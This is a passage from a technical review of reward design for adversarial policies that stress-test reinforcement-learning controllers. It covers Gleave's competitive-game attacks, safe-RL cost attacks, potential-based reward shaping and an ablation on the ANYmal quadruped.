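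The difficulty applies to any reward based only on the outcome. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), for example, scores the victim only on whether it completes its task, such as running far enough, and the adversary tries to lower that score. Exploration methods and auxiliary terms that reward partial progress can both help such an adversary reach its first success. However, auxiliary terms do not replace the failure term. When Shi and colleagues removed the survival penalty and kept the other terms, the robot did not fall.

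### Win or lose

The rules of a competitive game already define failure, so Gleave and colleagues used them in the founding test of a sparse failure reward. Their adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, based on whether it won or lost.

They attacked eleven victims in four simulated games:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids.
- You Shall Not Pass is the game of runner and blocker described earlier.
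- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, where the last one standing wins.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

The victims came from an earlier project at OpenAI, which had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze them and trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, they trained adversaries from five random seeds and scored the best one over 1,000 games. Taking the best of five is reasonable when searching for a weakness, since one working attack is enough, but it overstates what a single training run would achieve.

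In You Shall Not Pass, an adversarial blocker that never stood up won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal blocker. According to *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), the adversaries used the same algorithm and the same sparse reward as the normal opponents, and the main difference was whom they played. A normal blocker learned to block because it played a runner that kept improving. The adversary played one runner with a fixed policy, and it got the same reward whether it blocked the runner or lay on the ground until the runner fell over.

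The results in Sumo Humans were weaker. The adversary loses at once if it falls over there, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena instead of lying on the ground. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents.

A change to the rules probably mattered here too. In the original sumo game, the match was a tie if a player fell before the opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the player who fell. Under the original rule, their reward would have penalized the adversary for making a victim fall without contact, which is the kind of weakness they were looking for.

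The runner described earlier that could not see the adversary was a "masked" victim, which always received the same typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The mask hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary, so the attack depended on the runner observing the adversary.

Opponents that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. The adversary had to take particular positions to win.

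That 1% figure also makes it unclear how the adversary began to learn, since an untrained one should almost never win. Discounting may have helped. If a loss gives a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, losing at step 100 is worth −0.37 at the start of the episode and losing at step 300 is worth −0.05. An adversary that had never won could therefore still learn to lose later, and in You Shall Not Pass delaying the runner is a step towards stopping it. If the only reward were a bonus for winning, the adversary would have no such signal to learn from before its first win.

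These experiments show that a sparse failure reward can work, but not that it works better than reversing the victim's reward. The victims had trained mostly on a similar win-or-lose reward, with a dense component only at the beginning. Reversing that win-or-lose reward would have given the adversary nearly the same objective.

### Steering the controller to a target

Sometimes the attacker wants a more specific outcome than failure. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) trains a network that slightly alters everything the victim observes. Together, the network and the victim act as a single policy that pursues a reward the attacker chooses.

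Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with a place as the target. Their controllers drive a simple simulated robot to a goal. The adversary alters the motor commands and tries to bring the robot to a different location. With $d_t$ as the distance to that location, its reward is

$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = \begin{cases} d_{t-1} - d_t - I_t & \text{if } d_t > 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } d_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

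where $I_t$ is 1 if the robot is at its own goal and 0 otherwise. A step that brings the robot 0.02 closer to the target earns 0.02. This solves the problem of the first success, because the adversary can tell a good change from a bad one long before the robot arrives.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and new goals appeared whenever the robot reached either its own goal or the attacker's. In the easier of two environments, with the two goals at least 0.5 apart, the robot reached the attacker's goals 11.1 times per episode on average and its own 0.8 times. With a car-like robot, whose motion is harder to predict, the averages were 5.5 and 4.7, with wide variation between runs.

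These figures are for adversaries that observed only the controller's actions and the distance to the target. Adversaries that also received the controller's sensor readings did worse, reaching 6.2 and 1.5 targets respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actions already contain enough information and that the extra readings acted as noise.

### Breaking a safety limit

A controller may also have to stay within explicit limits, such as a maximum speed. Safe reinforcement learning trains it to maximise its reward while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, below a threshold. The cost typically increases by 1 for each step on which the controller breaks a limit. An attacker can then ignore the reward and try to raise the cost.

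Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, compared attacks on such controllers through false sensor readings. One attack maximised the cost. Another maximised the controller's own reward, which is the exact opposite of the zero-sum choice. In a task where a car earns reward for running fast below a speed limit, the results were:

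| Attack | Controller's return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.2 |
| Maximise the cost | 625 | 184 |
| Maximise the controller's reward | 625 | 184 |

The car broke the speed limit because speeding earns more reward. The controller had learned to give up some reward for safety, and both attacks undid that trade-off. An attack that lowers the return would tend to slow the car down, which makes it safer. Liu and colleagues saw this effect with an older attack designed to reduce the return. It reduced the return quite well but often kept the controllers away from dangerous states, and on one task it caused fewer violations than random noise.

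None of these attacks trains an adversary. They all compute each false reading from the controller's own network, and the two new ones also use its value estimates. The results are therefore evidence about which objective to choose, but not about how easily an adversary would learn to achieve it.

The arithmetic of the previous section also applies when the adversary's reward is the cost summed over an episode. If the adversary earns 1 for each step in violation, keeping a car above the speed limit for 500 more steps is worth 99.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while a crash that ends the episode earns nothing extra. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, as the permitted changes to a simulated drone's readings grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of episodes that ended early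 rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger limits the total cost fell, although the drone was flying more dangerously. In the same paper's driving task, the cost counts speeding but not collisions, so an adversary rewarded with it would have no reason to make the car crash.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, avoid the sum altogether. They define a safety margin $h(x)$, which is zero or more in a permitted state and negative in a forbidden one, and score an episode by its worst moment:

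$$\min_{t}\, h(x_t)$$

Their safety adversary tries to make this number as low as possible. In one of their tasks, a pole on a cart has to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical, so the margin could be $h = 0.2 - |\theta|$. Tilting the pole to 0.15 radians leaves a margin of 0.05, and 0.18 radians leaves 0.02. The adversary can therefore improve before breaking any limit, and it gains nothing from another violation that is no worse than the last.

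The controller trains against both a safety adversary and a separate performance adversary, which lowers the controller's return. Two existing safe-learning methods stayed within the safety limits without disturbances but violated them under attack. A controller trained against only the safety adversary stayed safe under both kinds of attack. Adding the performance adversary to training left the controller just as safe and raised its return considerably.

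## Dense auxiliary terms that lead the adversary towards a failure

A robot that lurches and catches itself has come closer to falling than one that walks on undisturbed, but the survival penalty is the same for both. To let the adversary learn from such near misses, Shi and colleagues added three auxiliary terms to its reward:

$$r^{\text{aux}}_t = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}} \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right)$$

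The terms measure how far the body tilts, how fast it tips, and how far the joints exceed their torque limits. To cause falls through commands and sensor readings, Shi and colleagues set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5.0, with a survival penalty of 1.0. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying every term by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of attacks.

### Tilt, shaking and overloaded joints

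The orientation term uses $g_z$, the vertical component of the direction of gravity in the robot's own frame. For a body tilted by an angle $\theta$, $g_z = -\cos\theta$, which is −1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it is on its side, and +1 when it is on its back. The term rises before most falls because a robot cannot topple without tilting. But the cosine is almost flat near upright, so a tilt of 10 degrees adds only 0.0015 per step to the adversary's reward compared with no tilt. A robot whose legs buckle can also hit the ground with its body level, in which case the term does not rise.

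The shaking term uses $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$, the speeds at which the body rolls sideways and pitches forwards or backwards. A push changes these speeds before it changes the angle, so they give an earlier warning than the tilt. Squaring them makes left and right rolls count equally and gives fast rotation extra weight. A roll rate of 1 rad/s adds 0.05 to the reward per step, as much as a 60-degree tilt. The term leaves out turning about the vertical axis, which a robot can do without losing its balance.

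In the torque term, $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$ and $\tau_{\lim,j}$ is that joint's soft limit, a threshold that the motor can exceed. A joint 10% above its limit adds 0.1 to the sum and 0.5 to the adversary's reward. High torques often come before a fall because a leg has to catch the body's weight in a bad position. But the term is zero as long as every joint stays within its limit, so it gives the adversary no guidance in that range.

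The shaking term also appears, with the opposite sign, in the reward of the controller under attack. Rudin and colleagues penalise the same squared roll and pitch rates with a weight of 0.05, relative to a weight of 1 for tracking the commanded speed. They also penalise joint torques, which mirrors the torque term, but over the whole range rather than only above a limit. Designers still use such penalties to keep the body steady, and *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots that also handle objects, includes both. So Shi and colleagues' reward resembles a zero-sum reward with the speed-tracking term removed and a failure term added. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, use a similar set of terms to attack a humanoid.

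### What a stumble is worth

The following table compares two invented states. In the first, the robot is walking normally. In the second, it has tilted by 40 degrees, is rolling at 2 rad/s and pitching at 1 rad/s, and has one knee 4% above its torque limit.

| | Walking upright | Stumbling |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | $0.1 \times (-1) = -0.10$ | $0.1 \times (-0.77) = -0.08$ |
| Shaking | $0.05 \times (0.3^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.01$ | $0.05 \times (2^2 + 1^2) = 0.25$ |
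| Torque | $0$ | $5 \times 0.04 = 0.20$ |
| Sum of auxiliary terms | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Sum with the survival penalty | −1.09 | −0.63 |

Under the survival penalty alone, both states would give a reward of −1. The auxiliary terms make their rewards differ by 0.46, almost entirely because of shaking and torque. PPO can therefore raise the probability of the pushes that led to the stumble even if no robot has ever fallen. The adversary still receives −0.63 per step while the robot stumbles, so a fall remains the better outcome for it.

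The shaking term also affects how the robot falls. In the comparison with human volunteers, the robot rolled at an average of 5.04 rad/s when the trained adversary made it fall, and at 1.53 to 2.80 rad/s when the three successful volunteers did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the adversary causes more severe damage. But with a shaking weight of 0.05, the adversary earns 1.27 per step for a roll at 5.04 rad/s and 0.12 for one at 1.53 rad/s. The volunteers had no such incentive to make the fall violent, so the gap probably reflects the reward as well as the adversary's skill.

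### Shaping that leaves the best attack unchanged

Researchers call adding guiding rewards "reward shaping", and it can go wrong in a well-known way. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

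Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent can then move back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, and without discounting this total eventually exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, each round trip gives −2, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

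Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode of $T$ steps. Each potential enters once when the agent arrives in a state and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves, so everything cancels except the two ends:

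$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every state that ends the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero. In both cases, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given starting state.

A good potential is an estimate of future return. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, and each move works as intended with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return.

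An adversary with a survival penalty faces the same kind of problem, with the fall as its goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its remaining return is about −100 when the robot is safe and 0 once it has fallen. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −100 for a robot walking upright, −50 for a stumbling one and 0 for a fallen one. Starting from upright, the shaping rewards are:

| Course of the attack | Shaping rewards | Discounted total |
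|---|---|---|
| The robot stays upright for ever | 1 at every step | 100 |
| It stumbles, then falls | 50.5, then 50 | 100 |
| It stumbles and never recovers or falls | 50.5, then 0.5 at every step | 100 |
| It stumbles, then walks on normally | 50.5, then −49, then 1 at every step | 100 |

The adversary earns 50.5 as soon as the robot stumbles, long before it has learned to cause a fall. But the total is 100 in every case, so the ranking of the attacks depends only on the survival penalty.

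The potential of the fallen robot has to be 0 for this to work. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same condition for any state that ends an episode. If the designer set the fallen robot's potential to −20, the attack that ends in a fall would lose 19.6 and the others would lose nothing. With the timeout correction described earlier, a state at the time limit keeps its ordinary potential instead of 0.

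### When prolonged stress beats a fall

The three terms of Shi and colleagues are not differences of potentials. The adversary receives them at every step the robot spends in a bad state, so their total depends on how long that state lasts. If the adversary kept the robot forever in the stumbling state described earlier, it would earn about 37 from these terms, whereas the potential-based rewards add up to 100 however long the stumble lasts.

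Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is safe for every task. Other additions can be safe for a particular task, so the theorem doesn't show that these terms led Shi and colleagues' adversary to the wrong behaviour. Whether they did depends on how much stress the adversary can sustain.

Until the robot fails, the adversary's reward per step is $r^{\text{aux}} - 1$, where $r^{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of the auxiliary terms. As with the zero-sum reward, the sign of this reward determines which outcome gives the adversary the higher return. If $r^{\text{aux}}$ stays above 1, the adversary gets more reward by prolonging the stress on the robot than by making it fall immediately. The same effect occurs in imitation learning, where *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) attributes it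 to the reward of 0 that training code implicitly assigns to the end of an episode.

With the published weights, shaking alone reaches the threshold when $0.05\,\omega^2 = 1$, at a combined roll and pitch rate $\omega$ of about 4.5 rad/s. Torque alone reaches it when the summed excess is 0.2. For a robot that stays nearly upright, the orientation term subtracts another 0.1, which raises these figures to 4.7 rad/s and 0.22.

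The shaking threshold would be hard to sustain. A body that rocks smoothly by 20 degrees to either side would need three full cycles per second to average the threshold value. The robot rolled faster than this when the trained adversary made it fall, but a fall at 5 rad/s turns the body through 90 degrees in only about 0.3 seconds.

The torque threshold looks easier to reach, because the excess is summed over twelve joints. If the soft limit were 90% of what each motor can deliver (an invented figure), two motors at full power would be enough. Shaking and torque also add up. Suppose the adversary can hold the robot at a shaking rate of 2 rad/s with a summed torque excess of 0.25:

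$$-1 - 0.1 + 0.05 \times 2^2 + 5 \times 0.25 = +0.35$$

Over 500 steps, this gives the adversary a total reward of 34.8, while making the robot fall at once gives it 0. Under the survival penalty alone, keeping the robot up for that long would give the adversary −99.3.

Shi and colleagues report no case in which their full reward had this effect. With that reward, their adversary made the robot fall, which suggests that it could not sustain that much stress within its limits, or at least did not learn to. The arithmetic also fits their finding that the robot did not fall when they removed the survival penalty, because the thresholds then drop to 1.4 rad/s of shaking or a summed torque excess of 0.02.

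Auxiliary terms well below the threshold can also change which attack is best. Suppose one attack topples the robot at step 50 with little disturbance beforehand, and another takes 100 steps to topple it but strains it enough to earn 0.5 per step in auxiliary rewards. The quick attack has a return of $-1.09 \times 39.5 = -43.1$, and the slow one has a return of $-0.5 \times 63.4 = -31.7$, so the adversary will learn the slow one. An adversary with large auxiliary weights is therefore not a reliable test of how quickly a robot can fall.

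### Detecting and preventing the problem

A designer can detect the problem by logging the failure term, each auxiliary term and the fall rate separately. If the auxiliary rewards keep rising while the fall rate stays flat and episodes run to the time limit, the adversary has probably learned to stress the robot without making it fall. It also helps to track the average total reward per step in episodes without a fall, because a positive value means that the adversary gains reward by keeping the robot up. Saved versions of the adversary are better compared by fall rate than by return.

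*DERAIL* (2020) offers a tiny environment for testing the training code itself. The agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 everywhere in one version and −1 everywhere in the other, so a sound learner should keep the episode going in the first version and end it early in the second. If an adversary's training code fails this test, it could produce or hide a preference for prolonged stress regardless of the reward weights.

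The simplest way to prevent this is to shrink the auxiliary weights. Dividing all three by five raises the thresholds to about 10 rad/s of shaking or a torque excess of 1.02, which would require all twelve joints to exceed their limits by 8.5% at once. It also shrinks the advantage of the stumbling state over normal walking from 0.46 to 0.09. The smaller weights may do little harm to learning before the first fall, when only the auxiliary terms distinguish one action from another, because many PPO implementations rescale their estimates of how well each action did. Alternatively, the designer can cap the sum of the auxiliary terms at, say, 0.9. The adversary then loses at least 0.1 reward on every step without a fall, so it never gains by passing up a fall that it could cause immediately, though it might still choose a slower fall over a quicker one.

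The weights can also start large and be reduced to zero during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) proposes a method of this kind for shaping rewards that may be misleading. By the end of training the learner is optimising only the original reward, so the guidance no longer affects which policy is best. If the weights reach zero before the adversary has caused any falls, it is left with only a survival penalty that never changes, so it seems sensible to start the reduction only once the adversary regularly makes the robot fall.

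The remaining option is to turn the same measurements into a potential. For example, the designer could combine tilt, shaking and torque into a score $p$ between 0 (walking normally) and 1 (about to fall), and set $\Phi = -100\,(1-p)$. The theorem holds even if the score is inaccurate, but a bad score can slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as using that potential as the initial value estimates. An adversary with a misleading potential is therefore like one that starts with wrong estimates and has to correct them.

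The designer can also reduce the weight of a potential during training without losing the guarantee, but each potential must be multiplied by the weight at its own step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the form as $\gamma\, w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$, where $w_k$ is the weight at step $k$. If the designer multiplied the whole difference by a shrinking weight instead, the potentials would no longer cancel.

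Other methods start from arbitrary bonuses, so the designer doesn't have to invent a potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts a bonus into potential form, including in episodes of varying length, which suits an adversary whose episodes end when the robot falls. In effect, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and the method subtracts their total at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the scaling factor is about 2 for a fall after 1.38 seconds, 7.4 for an episode of 200 steps and about 23,000 for one of 1,000 steps. A deduction that large would probably swamp everything else the adversary could learn from a long episode.

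*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) avoids the repayment by using the learner's own value estimates to correct the bonus at every step. According to Bahrpeyma, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than learning without a bonus. The guarantee depends on training converging to a stable policy.

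These guarantees do not ensure that PPO will find the best attack. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorems concern which policy is optimal, not how a neural network behaves during training. For example, Müller and Kudenko, whom Bahrpeyma cites, found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, even though in theory it should make no difference. A potential-based version of the three terms would remove the incentive for prolonged stress, but it might guide an adversary better or worse than the original terms do.

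### Steering the attack with the weights

Shi and colleagues also used the auxiliary weights to choose what kind of failure the adversary causes. They found that each training run settled on one kind of attack, although a controller may have several weaknesses. Training again from a different random seed can produce a different attack, but gives the tester no control over which. They therefore trained three adversaries with different weights, all attacking through commands and sensor readings:

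| Weight | Fall | Self-collision | Torque overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaking | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 5.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Survival penalty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the weights in the first column, the adversary made the robot fall over. With no auxiliary terms, it made the robot's body hit one of its front legs, which also counts as a failure under the paper's definition. With only the torque term, at four times its usual weight, it made the robot land on one foot in a position that pushed a knee motor past its torque limit.

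The self-collision shows that an adversary can sometimes start learning from the survival penalty alone. Such collisions presumably happened by chance often enough early in training for the adversary to learn from them. The auxiliary terms weren't needed to find a failure in that experiment, but they may have determined which one the adversary found.

With a torque weight of 20, the threshold falls to a summed excess of about 0.05. A single knee 10% above its limit earns the adversary 2 per step, twice the survival penalty, so the adversary would gain by keeping the robot standing under that load. A designer looking for falls has to avoid this incentive, but it is useful here because the overload is the failure the tester wants to find.

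The evidence for steering is thin because Shi and colleagues show only one example for each set of reward weights, without success rates or repeated runs. Since the random seed alone can change the attack, some of the differences between attacks could be due to chance. A stronger test would train several adversaries with each set of weights and count how often each failure occurred.

A potential-based version would give up some of this control because it leaves the best attack unchanged. It could steer the adversary only by influencing which attack it discovers first. A tester who wants both this guarantee and a particular failure can change the failure term instead, for example by ending the survival penalty when a knee exceeds its torque limit. A potential based on that knee's torque could then guide the adversary without adding an incentive to hold the knee just below the limit.

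## The quadruped ablation: which terms bring speed and which bring success

Based on the formulas so far, the failure term seems to reward the adversary for causing a fall, and the auxiliary terms seem to help it learn how. Shi and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a design to see what each contributes. They trained adversaries on five versions of the reward and recorded when training converged and whether the robot fell.

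### The robot and its attackers

The robot was ANYmal, and most of the attacks targeted one of two controllers. The simple controller is a network with two hidden layers that receives the 48 numbers described earlier. The contest-tested controller has a memory and receives those 48 numbers plus 293 more: 208 height samples of the surrounding terrain, 72 recent joint positions, velocities and targets, and 13 numbers describing gait rhythm.

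Each adversary was a small network that received the same observations as the controller it attacked and chose a new attack every 0.02 seconds. Against the simple controller, the adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis while the robot walked over flat ground at a commanded 0.4 m/s. Against the contest-tested controller, it could falsify the orientation reading, change the command and push the feet. None of these inputs could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error of 3 degrees took at least 0.2 seconds to build up.

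Shi and colleagues do not say which controller the ablation attacked. It was probably the simple one, because their zero-sum setting reverses the reward of Rudin and colleagues, and that reward trained the simple controller. The contest-tested controller comes from a different project, so reversing Rudin and colleagues' reward would presumably not have made the game zero-sum. The paper also does not give the ablation's reward weights or say whether the adversary attacked through pushes, commands or sensor readings.

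### Five rewards

| Adversary's reward | Convergence iteration | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival penalty and all auxiliary terms | 240 | Yes |
| Controller's reward with the sign reversed | 320 | No |
| No survival penalty | 280 | No |
| No orientation and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The robot fell under all three rewards that contain the survival penalty and under neither of the two that lack it. The auxiliary terms affected training time instead. Training took 2.7 times as long as with the full reward without the orientation and shaking terms, and 3 times as long without the torque term, but both attacks still worked. Removing the survival penalty delayed convergence by only 40 iterations, but the attack failed.

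The attack therefore needs the failure term to succeed, while the auxiliary terms speed up training. Rudin and colleagues' software trains a walking controller in minutes, and if an adversary learns at a similar pace, a threefold slowdown from leaving out an auxiliary term may not matter much. It would matter more in a slow simulator, or for a designer who has to train dozens of adversaries.

The invented stumble in the previous section suggests why the two slow runs took similar times, 650 and 720 iterations. The stumbling robot gave the adversary 0.46 more per step than the walking one, with 0.26 from tilt and shaking and 0.20 from torque, so removing either group leaves about half of the signal. The groups also help at different moments. A push shakes the body at once, but a joint may exceed its torque limit only later, when a leg has to catch the body's weight. This explanation is a guess,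 and the difference between the two times is too small to show which group matters more. Shi and colleagues removed the orientation and shaking terms together, so the ablation can't separate their effects either.

An adversary may also converge well after it first topples the robot. If it first does so at iteration 200 and then spends another 500 iterations learning to topple the robot sooner, its convergence iteration is 700. The auxiliary terms may have shortened the search for a first fall, the refinement afterwards, or both.

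### Why the failed adversaries converged early

Without the survival penalty, the reward consists only of the auxiliary terms. Any push that makes the robot shake or strain more increases that reward, so PPO can improve the adversary from the first iteration without having to discover a rare event such as a fall. Training levels off when the adversary cannot stress the robot further. The zero-sum adversary's task was similarly easy because every loss of tracking accuracy raised its reward, and it probably had more to gain from bad walking than from a fall.

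The learning curves of a successful and a failed adversary can look much the same. With the full reward, the auxiliary weights for falls from the previous section and $\gamma = 0.99$, the adversary's return is about −109 while the robot walks normally and about −55 once the adversary can topple it after 1.38 seconds (leaving out any extra reward for stress on the way down). Without the survival penalty, the return is about −9 during normal walking and about 37 if the adversary can keep the robot in the stumbling state. Both curves rise by roughly 50 and then go flat, but the robot falls only in the first case.

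The convergence times of 280 and 320 iterations are therefore not comparable with the other three, because in those two cases the adversary learned a different task. The reward without the torque term produced a higher fall rate than the one without the survival penalty, but it would look worse on the learning curves alone because it took more than twice as long to converge.

### What five results can support

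The ablation covers one robot and apparently one controller, and it reports each attack as a success or a failure. A "success" could mean that the robot fell in every episode or only in some. In a separate experiment on the simple controller, the full reward produced a fall every time, but there are no fall rates for the rewards missing an auxiliary term.

Shi and colleagues don't mention random seeds, the spread between runs or how they decided that training had converged. If each row of the table is a single run, the individual results are weak evidence. At 95% confidence, one success is compatible with a reward that works for as few as 5% of seeds, and one failure with a reward that works for as many as 95%. The gap between 240 and 280 iterations could easily be chance. The gap between 240 and 650 is harder to dismiss, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much the iteration count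 varies.

The pattern across rows isn't conclusive by itself either. Three successes and two failures assigned at random to the five settings would line up with the survival penalty one time in ten. The stronger reason to believe the pattern is that it matches how the adversary's return is calculated. A fall clearly increases that return only when the reward contains a large enough failure term or when the controller would otherwise keep earning positive rewards.

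The ablation lacks two informative settings. One is the run proposed earlier, with the reversed reward and an added fall penalty. The other is the survival penalty with no auxiliary terms. Shi and colleagues used that reward when they were looking for varied failures, and the adversary made the robot's body hit a leg. But that adversary attacked through commands and sensor readings, and a self-collision would not count as a fall in the ablation.

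A stronger test would switch the survival penalty and each of the three auxiliary terms on and off independently. Excluding the empty reward, this gives 15 rewards, or 150 training runs with ten seeds each, plus some runs for the reversed reward with and without a fall penalty. For every seed, the experimenters would report the fall rate over a few hundred episodes and how many simulated steps it took to first pass, say, 90%. Unlike convergence, that threshold means the same thing under every reward. If all ten seeds succeeded, the experimenters could be 95% confident that the reward works for at least 74% of seeds. Repeating the test on a second robot would show whether the pattern depends on ANYmal's body or on this controller's training reward.

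### Whether the full reward finds real weaknesses

Shi and colleagues ran several other experiments with a reward that combines a survival penalty and auxiliary terms. These experiments show whether the resulting adversary finds anything useful, but not which terms are necessary, because none of them compares this reward with another.

The four random push tests described earlier never toppled the simple controller's robot in 1,000 trials. Those pushes did not depend on what the robot was doing, whereas the adversary can time each push to the robot's posture. Part of the adversary's advantage may therefore come from observing the robot, which would help any attacker that could do the same.

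The human volunteers could watch the robot too, and they could push it with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis and take over its sideways and turning commands. Still, 97 of the 100 failed to topple it. To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues hid the joint readings from the adversary and let it change its attack only five times a second. The adversary still toppled the robot in about a third of the fastest volunteer's time.

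The comparison is less fair in practice time, because each volunteer had only five minutes. Shi and colleagues do not give their batch size, but at the 98,304 steps per iteration used in *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, 240 iterations would amount to about 131 hours of simulated walking. The result shows that people with a background in robotics rarely find this weakness in a short test, but they might find it with more time.

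Shi and colleagues also planted a weakness to see whether the adversary would find it. They trained a version of the simple controller on pushes that came only from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, which left it vulnerable to sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After retraining against that adversary, the robot resisted those pushes but was still vulnerable to pushes in the opposite direction, and a second adversary found this weakness. The experiment is a good check on the reward because the experimenters knew in advance which weakness the adversary should find.

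Shi and colleagues trained another controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons, applied in every direction and changed five times a second. It withstood stronger forces than a controller trained without random forces, but a learned attack with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

Shi and colleagues also tested an attack on the real ANYmal, running the contest-tested controller. The adversary came from simulation and attacked only the orientation reading and the command, because the simulated pushes are hard to reproduce accurately on a physical robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, it destabilised the robot in simulation and in reality, although the real test was stopped before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the attack failed in both.

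This weakness is at the edge of normal operation, because the robot's orientation estimate can be wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground and by more on slippery or uneven ground. But 2 degrees may not be safe, because Shi and colleagues shrank the output of an adversary trained for 3 degrees, and one trained for 2 degrees might find a different sequence that works.

The results of retraining the controller also suggest that the weakness was real. During retraining, the robot faced the learned adversary instead of random disturbances 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot still followed the commanded speed about as well as before, with its average error changing by at most 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. It also kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost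 it. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with a controller given the same extra training without the adversary, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone.

Finally, they used the same reward and attack limits against a Unitree A1, a different quadruped, whose controller has no neural network. It plans each movement by solving a model of the robot's physics. The attack succeeded in simulation. Because such a controller has no training reward to reverse, an attacker who wanted a zero-sum adversary would first have to invent a reward for the controller.

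### Later experiments on legged robots

An adversary with a reversed reward can still make the robot fall. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked the sensor readings of a simulated ANYmal with an adversary whose reward was exactly the negative of the controller's. The robot never fell without an attack, but under attack it fell in 4 of 10 episodes on flat ground, 3 of 10 on hills and 3 of 10 among obstacles.

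The likely reason is the controller's reward, which has only two terms:

$$r = 0.3\,\min(v_x,\ 4) - 0.00004 \sum_j \tau_j^2$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed in m/s and $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$. On flat ground without an attack, the robot ran at 3.7 m/s and earned about 0.975 per step, which puts the torque penalty at about 0.135. With the same torques, the reward becomes negative only if the robot slows below 0.45 m/s. Doubling every torque would raise this threshold to only 1.8 m/s. Above that speed, the robot still earns positive rewards, so a zero-sum adversary does better by making it fall. The failure of the zero-sum attack in the ablation is therefore evidence about the reward of Rudin and colleagues, which has many penalties for poor walking, and does not generalize to every controller.

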